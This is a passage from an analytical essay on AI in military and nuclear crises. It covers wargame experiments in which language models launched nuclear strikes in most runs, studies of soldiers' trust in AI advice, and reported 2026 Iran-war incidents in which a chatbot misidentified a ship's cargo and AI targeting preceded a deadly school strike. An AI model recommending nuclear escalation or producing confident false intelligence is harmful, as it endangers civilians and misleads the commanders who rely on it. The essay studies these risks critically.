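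To find the cause, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to use for its analysis in the scenario where Alpha was ahead. Given an English prompt, the model launched in 93% of runs when it wrote its analysis in English and in 37% when it wrote in Japanese. Moral duty and the loss of life came up more often in the Japanese answers. Touchent suggests that the model's reasoning in Japanese is influenced by Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, which reflects memories of the atomic bombings.

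This may be right, but another result from the same experiment complicates it. The English prompt alone produced launches in 40% of runs. When Touchent added an instruction to analyse the situation in English, the rate rose by 53 points, even though the prompt was already in English. That is almost as large as the 56-point difference between English and Japanese analysis. Claude's choice in this scenario seems to have been so evenly balanced that almost any change to its instructions could change the outcome. The experiment also can't rule out translation problems, because another Claude model translated the prompts, although the case that combined an English prompt with Japanese analysis involved no translation.

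### Instructions that reduce escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether a sentence in the instructions could make a model less aggressive. They used a version of Rivera and colleagues' wargame, with a small model from the French company Mistral playing all eight countries. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The researchers ran ten games with each set of instructions.

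With the standard instructions and a temperature of 1, the average escalation score was 6.37. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced it by 38%, and lowering it to 0.01 reduced it by 48%. Adding a summary of research on escalation, about 50 words long, reduced it by only 8%. Asking each country to write down, before it acted, how it would balance its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions reduced the score by 28%. Asking it to write about ways to de-escalate reduced the score the most, by 57% to 2.76. Nuclear actions fell from about six across the ten games to none.

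Conflicts still intensified during the games. On the last day the average score was 11.1 with the standard settings, 6.7 with the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the instruction to consider de-escalation. The game also didn't measure whether countries achieved their other aims, so a model that surrendered immediately would have looked like a success.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results support only the narrower claim that users' instructions can greatly reduce escalation by one small model in one game. They chose a model with little safety training because they expected it to be hard to control, but its responses do not show how larger models would behave. The effect also depends on who writes the instructions, and a staff that wanted bolder options could presumably get them just as easily.

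### What a single answer is worth

GPT-5.2 took part in three of the experiments described so far. It recommended nuclear use in less than 0.01% of its answers in the 2026 benchmark, but launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's game. In Payne's tournament its restraint largely disappeared when there was a deadline. These results don't fit any single description of how escalatory the model is.

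Some of this variation is reasonable. An adviser should give different advice when a launch can't bring retaliation, as in Touchent's game, because striking first is much less dangerous for the attacker. But advice should not depend on chance or on whether an officer asks in English or Japanese. Models differ in their average answers to a fixed set of questions, which could help a defence ministry choose between them, but those averages do not reliably predict what a model will say when the options, the instructions or the topic change. "Escalatory" therefore describes a model together with the way people question it, so a ministry would have to test the model as it plans to use it.

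A single answer looks like a considered judgement to a commander who asks only once. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 40% of its answers to a certain question. A commander who receives that advice has no way to tell that a second answer would probably be different. If two headquarters each ask once, there is a 48% chance (2 × 0.4 × 0.6) that only one of them is advised to make the threat. An officer who already favours a threat could also keep asking until the model recommends one.

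Asking a model several times would expose much of this disagreement and is usually quick, but it works less well for rare advice. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in only 10% of its answers, five attempts will miss it 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). Lowering the temperature would make the answers agree more often, but a commander could mistake that agreement for confidence.

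## Whether people follow the machine's assessment

A wrong assessment does harm only if somebody acts on it, and the argument about AI in crises depends on the assumption that commanders usually will. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on identifying targets, in which soldiers have been more sceptical of software than this assumption implies. But identifying a target is much simpler than judging whether a rival state means to attack.

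### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias is trusting a machine too much. It can lead people to act on a wrong alert, or to do nothing because no alert came. Algorithm aversion is trusting a machine too little, which can lead people to ignore a correct alert. Neither term applies to a commander who accepts a well-supported assessment or rejects a poorly supported one.

Suppose two navies face each other in a disputed strait, and one side's submarines leave harbour. The other side's software classifies the departure as either preparation for an attack or a routine patrol, and the commander using it can accept or reject that assessment.

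| Software's assessment | What the submarines are doing | If the commander accepts it | If the commander rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Patrolling | He may strike a fleet that posed no threat | The crisis stays calm |
| Attack | Preparing to attack | He can protect his ships in time | The attack surprises him |
| Patrol | Patrolling | The crisis stays calm | He may strike a fleet that posed no threat |
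| Patrol | Preparing to attack | The attack surprises him | He can protect his ships in time |

A needless strike can therefore result from trusting the software too much or too little. Training officers to distrust the software would help if it tends to overestimate threats, but would do harm if it rated the threat lower than everyone involved did.

The earlier worked example shows roughly how a commander's trust in the software could affect his decision. In that example, an alarm in a crisis meant a 72% chance of attack, and striking first looked better than waiting if the chance was above 60%. Suppose the commander's own estimate is 5% and he takes a weighted average of the two figures. He passes 60% only if he gives the software more than about 82% of the weight. Now suppose the software's estimate is 12%, but the commander is frightened and 80% sure of an attack. He drops below 60% only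 if he gives the software more than about 29% of the weight. A commander who weighted the two estimates equally would wait in both cases. Real people don't average estimates this precisely, but the example suggests that moderate trust can be safer than either extreme.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The largest experiment on the subject is a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the survey's design and reports a repeat of it with American officer cadets.

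Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the algorithm or analyst as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

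In the full survey, people changed their answers more often when the advice came from an algorithm than from a human, and especially when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested. Horowitz and Kahn also found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

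The follow-up, in May 2025, involved 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where the picture held enough information to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Those percentages seem to include trials in which the algorithm was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the estimates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

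The cadets also paid more attention than the public to the quality of the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). They switched about equally often for algorithms and humans. The matched public sample barely responded to either difference. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people.

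Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' better judgement, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, which may explain part of the difference. In the practice rounds they got 77% of the aircraft right and the public only 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the gap remained after a statistical adjustment that included practice scores. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI tools became far more familiar in that time. West Point selects its students as well as training them, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

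The study's figures for algorithm aversion look less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of rounds and the public in 45%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. They count a round as aversion whenever the algorithm was right and the participant did not switch. They write that they kept only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, which should leave about 260 easy rounds for the cadets, but they report 516, close to the total number of easy rounds with algorithmic advice. If the count includes rounds in which the algorithm and the participant agreed, many of the cadets counted as averse had been right the first time and had no reason to switch.

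### A replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, came much closer to military practice. It tested a replica of a decision-support system that armed forces use to choose targets, in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which the security expert Schneier (2026) reproduces in full in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The aversion was strongest when a strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their surroundings. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate them more thoughtfully.

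A reader commenting under Schneier's post reports that both experiments compared recommendations from AI with those from human analysts, and that the second also showed participants three pieces of the source data. Participants' preference for human analysts shrank when they could see this data. The reader also reports that men, political conservatives and participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

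These results concern advice to use force. An officer who distrusts such advice holds fire, so aversion limits escalation. The same officer might also distrust software that classified an approaching aircraft as harmless, which would make shooting more likely. Kahn and colleagues count the Vincennes shootdown as a case of this kind, in which the crew rejected a correct identification. This slightly oversimplifies the case because, although the ship's equipment recorded the airliner's climb and civilian code, one sailor also reported a military code.

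Another reader wonders whether the Israeli participants were more careful because researchers were watching. He contrasts the findings with reports that officers in Gaza took as little as 20 seconds to approve targets from Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants. Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the officers were following a policy. An army can order its officers to rely on software more than its accuracy justifies, even if each of them would be sceptical when deciding alone.

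### Why the results differ

The American and Israeli findings conflict less than the terms "bias" and "aversion" suggest. Kahn and colleagues measured whether people followed wrong advice and rejected right advice, while the Israeli experiments compared people's reactions to AI with their reactions to human analysts. By the Israeli measure, the West Point cadets showed neither bias nor aversion, since they changed their answers about as often for AI as for human analysts. Someone who follows bad advice from software 8% of the time may follow bad advice from colleagues just as often.

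The stakes also differed. The cadets risked only misidentifying an aircraft in a pattern-matching exercise, while the Israeli participants were deciding whether to approve a hypothetical strike that might kill civilians. People may accept a machine's help in comparing tail shapes but want a human analyst to share responsibility for a killing. This is one possible explanation for why aversion rose with the expected harm.

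Short experiments also give people little time to get used to a system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a system give good answers for six months may check its next answer less carefully than a participant in a 12-minute survey. Improving a system can therefore make its rare mistakes more dangerous. The earlier incidents fit this pattern, since Patriot crews had learned to trust their software, while missile-warning officers had dealt with repeated false alarms.

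Explanations can help people assess a recommendation, but they can also lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. The Israeli participants seem to have used the source data to think about the recommendation. Kahn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A fluent paragraph of reasons may only make a wrong answer more convincing, so a useful explanation gives an officer something to check, such as the date of a photograph.

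Time pressure probably matters too, but these results provide little evidence about its effect. Every round of the aircraft task gave people ten seconds or less, so the task cannot show how they would use ten minutes.

### From targets to intentions

Someone identifying an aircraft can compare it with a reference picture and later learn whether they were right. A government judging a rival's intentions has no reference picture, and the rival may be trying to deceive it. The government may not learn for decades whether it was right, as the argument over Able Archer shows.

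The error rates for the cadets and the public come only from rounds in which people could check the algorithm's advice. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds because a hidden feature made checking impossible, but those rounds most resemble judging intentions. Leaders who cannot check an assessment have more reason to defer to it, but they also hold strong opinions about their rivals and may dismiss an assessment that contradicts them. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

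Leaders also make such decisions in groups. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, imagine an AI adviser at a meeting of the US National Security Council and consider how it would affect the speed of decisions, officials' perceptions and groupthink. An AI assessment could break up a false consensus by raising a possibility nobody had mentioned, or strengthen one if officials who already agree with the assessment treat it as independent confirmation. Experiments on individuals cannot show which of these would happen.

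Some crisis research does use experienced officials. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the think tank CSIS, used games run in early 2023 about a crisis between nuclear powers. The players had at least ten years of experience in national security. But the study varied what they knew about the rival's use of AI, which is different from testing whether they would trust an AI assessment of the rival.

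### The cargo of a Chinese ship

Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* summarises a CNN investigation of a case from the spring of 2026 that is closer to the situation people worry about. During the war with Iran, an American special operations analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot drew on public and classified material and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then had AI write up the finding in the usual format for intelligence reports. Aircraft had taken off and an armed team was getting ready to board by the time an official looked more closely and found the mistake.

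One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". That claim is hard to judge, because boarding a ship falls well short of war and nobody knows how China would have reacted. But in this episode people acted on a mistaken reading of hostility, which the experiments could only imitate.

It also involves a problem that the experiments left out. Participants in the aircraft task always knew whether their adviser was an algorithm or a human. Once a chatbot's answer has been written into an ordinary intelligence report, readers may not know where the judgement came from, so even an officer who distrusts AI would not know to discount it. Thorne similarly writes that an error repackaged as an official report gains authority it does not deserve. Scepticism among senior commanders is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears, unless reports record which conclusions came from software.

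A deadlier case may involve the same kind of trust. On 28 February 2026, missiles hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 people. Common Dreams' *Apologies to Caligula*, an opinion column, relays a Bloomberg report that overreliance on Maven, the American military's AI targeting system, was a major factor, as was outdated intelligence about the site. According to the column, planners were rushing to identify about 1,000 targets and had little time to check the list. The US government has not accepted responsibility for the strike.

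If the account is right, a shortage of people may have been as much the cause as bias in their thinking. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using Maven, with 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some people in the larger cell would have known which photographs were old, even though most were probably not looking for mistakes. A small staff can check each target carefully only if it handles fewer targets.

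### Slovic and Lin on human weakness

The ship case, in which a chatbot only described a cargo and people sent the boarding party, fits an argument by the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in October 2026, they argue that AI could contribute to nuclear war without launching a weapon or recommending a strike, because it amplifies ordinary human weaknesses. They expect it to worsen blind spots in people's thinking, speed up spirals of escalation and flood leaders with information.

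Research on how people think about mass death has identified these blind spots. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes psychic numbing, a loss of emotional sensitivity to large-scale suffering, which can make the killing of hundreds of thousands of enemy civilians feel less significant. It also describes the affect heuristic, the habit of judging risks and benefits by one's immediate feelings. An earlier paper by Slovic and Lin, as summarised in Quist's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions*, adds the prominence effect, the tendency to let the most easily defended consideration, such as national security, settle a decision that involves many other considerations.

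The Israeli experiments offer some support for the idea that these weaknesses persist when AI is introduced, since vengeful participants approved more strikes. Showing that AI amplifies the weaknesses would require evidence that vengefulness has a larger effect when the recommendation comes from software than when it comes from a human analyst. The finding on collateral damage suggests the opposite, because participants were most reluctant to follow the AI when many civilians were at risk. However, psychic numbing concerns death tolls far larger than a single air strike would likely cause, so officers who are careful about one building could still be numb to the destruction of a city.

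The claim about information overload is plausible but also lacks a direct test. In the second Israeli experiment, participants' aversion fell when they received more information, but three pieces of source data are hardly enough to overload anyone. The ship case suggests another way that overload could lead to the same danger. An analyst with too much to read asks a chatbot to summarize it, and the summary leaves out the evidence that would have exposed the mistake.

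None of the experiments on human trust included an adversary who could respond, so they cannot show whether trust in software speeds up a spiral of escalation. That depends largely on whether AI gives people more or less time to check an assessment.

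## Whether AI shortens or lengthens the time to decide

The third premise, that AI leaves people less time to check, can be tested by working out decision time:

decision time = warning time − detection − analysis − communication − execution

Warning time runs from the start of an attack until it arrives. Detection ends when a sensor picks up the attack, analysis ends when someone can say what it probably is, and communication ends when the decision-makers know about it. Execution comes after the decision but uses the same warning time, because an order is useless if the forces have no time left to carry it out.

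Software can shorten several of these steps. It can also help an attacker prepare faster, which cuts the defender's warning time. So whether leaders have more time to decide depends on both sides' software and on how leaders use the minutes it saves.

### A missile with a thirty-minute flight

The usual example is a Russian land-based missile fired at the United States. Bruce Blair (2019), a former American missile launch officer, described the response minute by minute in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*. In his account, the first warheads land 27 to 30 minutes after launch, and the table uses 27.

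| Stage | Minutes after launch | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: a satellite picks up the missile's heat | 0–1 | 1 |
| Analysis: warning teams report how confident they are | 1–4 | 3 |
| Communication: officers reach and brief the president | 4–10 | 6 |
| Decision | 10–17 | 7 |
| Execution: the order goes out and the missiles leave their silos | 17–27 | 10 |

The president therefore has 27 − 1 − 3 − 6 − 10 = 7 minutes.

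Other estimates differ. Jeffrey Lewis, writing for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives the president two or three minutes at best. Andrew Brown, also writing for NTI, cites an upper limit of twelve. Part of the difference comes from assumptions about how long a launch takes. Brown allows two minutes for launching land-based missiles, while in a 1975 RAND report described by the National Security Archive (2019), they reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

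Suppose software cut the analysis from three minutes to one, and better communications cut another six minutes to four. The president would have 11 minutes instead of seven. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency conference in time, so the extra minutes could let more of them take part. Clearer displays might also help. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by Congress, reported that the Air Force was leading work on a decision-support tool for the president, who would otherwise probably learn about an attack through a voice or video call.

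However, those four minutes would come early in the flight. Ground radars detect the missiles only 10 to 15 minutes after launch, and until then the president has no independent reading to compare with the satellite's. Faster software can't bring a missile into a radar's view sooner. Once the radars had reported, the president would still have between two and seven minutes to decide.

The decision to launch could be made later only if carrying it out took less than ten minutes. A pre-programmed firing sequence takes half of that time, and checking that the order is genuine takes another two or three minutes. Skipping the checks would save time but make an unauthorised launch easier.

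### A missile from a submarine

A submarine near the coast leaves far less time. The Defense Post's *How to Increase Nuclear Crisis Stability* (2023), a commentary, puts the warning at as little as five to ten minutes. With ten minutes of warning and Blair's other figures, the president's decision time is

10 − 1 − 3 − 6 − 10 = −10 minutes.

Even if analysis and communication took no time, the time left to decide would be −1 minute. Brown's two-minute launch time is more favorable. It gives −2 minutes with today's procedures and 2 minutes, hardly enough to hear the options, with the four minutes that software and better communications saved in the earlier example.

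Flights this short may threaten missile silos less than they seem to. In *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated that existing submarine missiles on unusually low, fast paths could hit bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away, but that hardened targets would require a warhead able to manoeuvre. The CIA had judged in *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) that Soviet submarines were unlikely to use such paths at all. Both assessments are old. The greater danger to decision time may be an attack on the leaders, which Chambers and colleagues consider the most worrying case.

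Missiles shortened decision time long before anyone proposed using AI. When bombers were the main threat, northern radar stations gave the president an hour or more of warning, according to *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, a magazine article reposted by Reader Supported News. Newer weapons may shorten decision time again. Chambers and colleagues warned that advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring vehicles could approach without timely detection, and that sensors able to track them were many years away. If sensors miss a weapon for most of its flight, faster analysis recovers little of the lost time.

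### A crisis that lasts for days

Analysis takes up much more time in a conventional crisis. Suppose an army begins massing near a border and will be ready to attack in 72 hours. A satellite needs 6 hours to get a clear picture, analysts need 12 to compare it with earlier exercises, officials need 6 to inform their allies, and reinforcements need 24 to arrive. That leaves leaders 24 hours to decide. If software cuts the analysis to one hour, they have 35 hours.

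Eleven hours is enough time to send another reconnaissance flight, telephone the other government and wait for an answer. Software can also speed up communication. In AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), an American general describes AI "bots" that converted top secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds during the war with Iran, which made it easier to share with drone operators.

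Software can do little to speed up most of what takes time in a slow crisis, such as moving troops, persuading allies and waiting for the adversary to reply. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and his advisers spent most of a week arguing over how to respond. A program could have translated Khrushchev's letter in seconds, but they would still have had to wait for him to write it.

Chambers and colleagues considered a regional war in which an enemy had already used nuclear weapons. An American president would have no fixed deadline for responding, but might feel pressure to act within hours or days because the enemy could strike again, its troops were digging in or allies were losing confidence. If AI saved time in such a war, leaders could use it to check their information, or they could set an earlier deadline.

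### Where eight saved minutes go

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, January 2024), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp of the Center for a New American Security argue that AI could lower nuclear risk by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more likely to survive. Agahi adds that software could speed up the processing of satellite and radar data, which analysts may struggle to keep up with in a crisis. On this view, leaders would learn sooner what is happening and have more time to verify it.

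SIPRI warns that decision-support systems and automated weapons may push leaders to react faster, and that the pace of AI-driven warfare could leave them less time to decide and lead them to misread events or overreact. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that states' beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, affect the risks they will take with AI in the nuclear domain. A state that fears its rival has become faster may therefore respond sooner, even without proof.

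The same software could either shorten or lengthen the time to decide. Suppose a navy sees a rival's missile boats leave harbour and expects them to be in firing range in 30 minutes. Detection takes 2 minutes, analysis 10, communication 3 and execution 5, so the commander has 10 minutes to decide. As in the earlier example, the chance of attack after the first alarm is 72%, and striking first looks better than waiting when that chance is above 60%. A drone could take a second look, but that would take 15 minutes, so the commander strikes without it.

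New software then cuts the analysis from 10 minutes to 2, which gives the commander 18 minutes to decide. That is enough time for the drone to reach the boats. It finds no sign of an attack, the estimate falls to 12%, and the commander waits.

Now suppose the commander's superiors, worried that the rival has similar software, order any strike to take place eight minutes earlier. The commander again has only 10 minutes to decide, which is too short to use the drone. The commander therefore strikes sooner, based on the same 72% estimate as before.

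In this second version, AI has led to a missed chance to check, but it hasn't shortened decision time. It would do that only if the deadline came earlier by more minutes than the software saves. If the rival used AI to prepare its boats 12 minutes faster, the time left to decide would be 18 − 2 − 2 − 3 − 5 = 6 minutes, four fewer than before anyone had the software. The claim that AI shortens decision time is therefore more plausible for conventional attacks, where planning and preparation can speed up, than for a ballistic missile, whose flight time stays the same.

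The wording of an alert can also affect how people use the time they have to decide. Scharre and Depp imagine an algorithm trained to recognise a missile being fuelled. An analyst who reads "fueling" may look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" already supplies a conclusion that may be wrong.

### Who sets the deadline

A government feels most pressure to respond early when it could lose its weapons by waiting. American missiles in silos cannot move, so an attack on them creates a deadline for launching them. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, a Union of Concerned Scientists blog post, traces the president's short timeline to the Cold War aim of launching those missiles before an attack could destroy them. That timeline has persisted even though most American nuclear weapons are now on submarines. In Blair's timeline, the submarines fire 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch,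 after the first Russian warheads have landed.

Doctrine can shorten or extend the deadline without any change in equipment. According to a critique from the Carter administration, described by the National Security Archive, a president could decide to retaliate within minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Brown likewise wants presidents to ask for plans in which American forces wait days before retaliating.

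Chambers and colleagues think the danger is smaller than this suggests. The United States has a policy of not relying on a launch before impact, and an attack on a few silos would create little pressure to launch because many other weapons would survive. They would still keep the option of launching before impact, since it makes a first strike look riskier to an enemy. They also warn that a president might make the opposite mistake and hesitate while an adversary prepares further nuclear strikes that a prompt attack could have limited. These are fair points, but the policy only helps if a president remembers, with minutes left, that no launch is required.

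The time available to decide varies by country. SIPRI expects faster decision-making to matter most where forces can launch on warning, as in Russia and the United States. France has no such posture, while China and India have promised not to use nuclear weapons first and typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. But India and Pakistan are neighbours, so missiles between them have a shorter distance to travel. SIPRI also thinks that AI-assisted surveillance and precision weapons could endanger smaller arsenals such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea. Even with excellent, rapid warnings, a state in that position could feel that it had to act on them at once.

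The Soviet Union used automation to give its leaders more time to decide. Perimeter, a system from the 1980s, reportedly had sensors to detect a nuclear attack. If they detected one while the system was active, it would wait a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If none came, it would pass the authority to launch to a relatively junior officer. In theory, leaders could wait out a doubtful warning, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they were dead. Scharre and Depp think the extra time is not worth the greater risk that an accident could lead to nuclear war.

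### The war with Iran

In June, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) found that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI less priority than planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The largest example so far of these non-nuclear uses is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, which involves conventional targeting rather than nuclear warning.

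In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed in a video that the military was using "a variety of advanced AI tools", which he said sifted data in seconds so that leaders could decide "faster than the enemy can react". TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* also reports him saying that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. A spokesman for the command told Bloomberg's Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, that AI initially screened the data so that human analysts could concentrate on verification and higher-level analysis, but he declined to name any of the tools.

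Unnamed people familiar with the operations told Bloomberg that US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, and that Claude was among the language models running on it. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that, during the preparations, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. One of the newspaper's sources said the system had turned weeks of planning into something close to real time. The Pentagon did not immediately comment.

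The time saved apparently went to both verification and faster action. The spokesman said there was more time to verify, while Cooper stressed acting before the enemy could. An anonymous Pentagon official told AP that the aim was to speed up strikes by helping troops find targets more quickly, but officers at Special Operations Command talked about relieving their people of routine work.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Planners can check a list of targets for weeks and then strike them all in a day, so the first day's average of one target every 86 seconds doesn't show how long anyone had to consider each one. At half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 21 people working around the clock for a day.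 But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have for such reviews is "exceedingly small".

The strike on the school in Minab shows why time alone is not enough to prevent mistakes. According to press accounts of a preliminary inquiry, the school had been separate from the neighbouring military base since 2016, but military databases still listed the site as a target. Correcting the entry required someone to check a recent image, and there were years to do so before the war. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, and AI's role remains uncertain.

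None of this shows that the pace of targeting caused escalation. American and Israeli leaders chose to start the war, so rapid targeting did not force it on them. Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November, but a war can last a long time for many reasons. That month, Iran's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that rapid technological advances increase the risks of escalation and miscalculation. He represented a party to the war, and his claim needs evidence about particular decisions.

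That evidence could take two forms, neither of which has become public. Records might show that the system's faster pace led American commanders to skip a check they had time to make, and that the resulting strike widened the war. Or Iranian officers might testify that they fired missiles early because they expected American software to find their launchers within the hour. The second seems the more likely way for speed to cause escalation, since a commander who expects to lose a weapon soon has a reason to use it now.

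## Automated systems on both sides reacting to each other

The fourth premise concerns exchanges in which software on one side responds to software on the other, and the fighting grows before people can step in. Researchers call this a flash war. Nobody makes the decision to fire in such an exchange, whereas an Iranian officer who fired early because he feared American software would still be making it himself.

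### How a flash war might start

Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats. The first navy's boats call in two more boats whenever a foreign boat comes within five kilometres. The second navy's boats turn on their targeting radar whenever they are outnumbered. The first navy's boats jam any targeting radar, and the second navy's boats open fire when they are jammed. Under these rules, one boat drifting off course could start a battle. This would be accidental escalation because nobody in authority wanted it, even though every boat did what its designers intended and each rule probably looked sensible to the officers who approved it.

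Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer made a similar argument in 2017 about two swarms of armed drones operating close together in a crisis. Either swarm could destroy the other within seconds, so both sides would need software that acts without waiting. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame might start the shooting. Sunlight probably caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983 too, but Petrov had minutes to consider whether the alarm was real.

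Michael Horowitz, who also worked on the aircraft-recognition survey, applied the idea to the Cuban missile crisis in 2019. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes his example, in which Kennedy's ships have standing instructions to fire on any Soviet vessel that tries to run the blockade. Horowitz also argued that leaders might not do this, because armed forces in a crisis value few things more than control over their own decisions.

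An automated system can provoke the other side without firing anything itself. Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation scholar, described a scenario to Keating in which an American long-range missile with a conventional warhead fails to launch against a target in China. Battle-management software then reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The submarine may be the most efficient choice, but using it could cut China's time to judge whether the attack is nuclear from minutes to seconds.

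The software's goal could also lead it to escalate. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, compares the situation of two systems, each trying to win, to a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by escalating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had escalated. Players who meet repeatedly can learn to hold back, but rival armed forces have little chance to let their software practise against each other before a war.

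### A simple reaction model

A small model separates two things that the phrase "flash war" runs together. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured these numbers for real forces. Let r be the size of each response compared with the move it answers. After n exchanges,

level of force = first move × r^n.

If each response is 1.2 times the last move, ten exchanges multiply the level of force by 1.2^10, or about six, while a ratio of 0.9 reduces it to 0.9^10, or about a third. Suppose people need five minutes to notice the exchange and stop it. The table shows the level of force at that point, compared with the first move.

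| Time per response | Exchanges in five minutes | Level if r = 1.2 | Level if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 30 seconds | 10 | 6 times | 35% |
| 5 seconds | 60 | 56,000 times | 0.2% |

No force could fight at 56,000 times its opening level, so in practice the exchange would stop when the weapons within range ran out. An exchange grows when each response is larger than the last, and people can stop it only if the responses come slowly enough for them to step in. Fast software that responds with slightly less force than it received would end a clash sooner than people could.

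The two sides may respond differently. If one answers with 1.5 times what it received and the other with 0.6 times, each round trip multiplies the level by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the exchange dies down. One cautious side can end a spiral alone, although it takes more fire than it returns. Even a shrinking exchange can do a lot of damage. If each side answers with 0.9 times what it received (r = 0.9), an opening salvo of 10 missiles leads to 100 in total before the exchange ends.

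People can also escalate when they respond to each other. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, describes the Sigma games, two games about Vietnam that senior American officials played in 1964. The players answered each move with a slightly more escalatory one. The games correctly suggested that military involvement would be long and expensive, but the officials pursued much the same policy anyway. Slower software would not solve this problem, because the officials had time to stop and chose not to.

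The model's weakest assumption is that r stays constant. A navy might tolerate the loss of ten drones but respond very differently to the first dead sailor. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official whom Keating interviewed, describes "wormhole escalation", in which a conflict skips several rungs of the escalation ladder at once. A system that looked stable in a hundred small clashes could still fail in one that crossed a threshold such as the first death.

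### The Flash Crash

The usual evidence for flash wars comes from the stock market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5% or 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on the crash that September.

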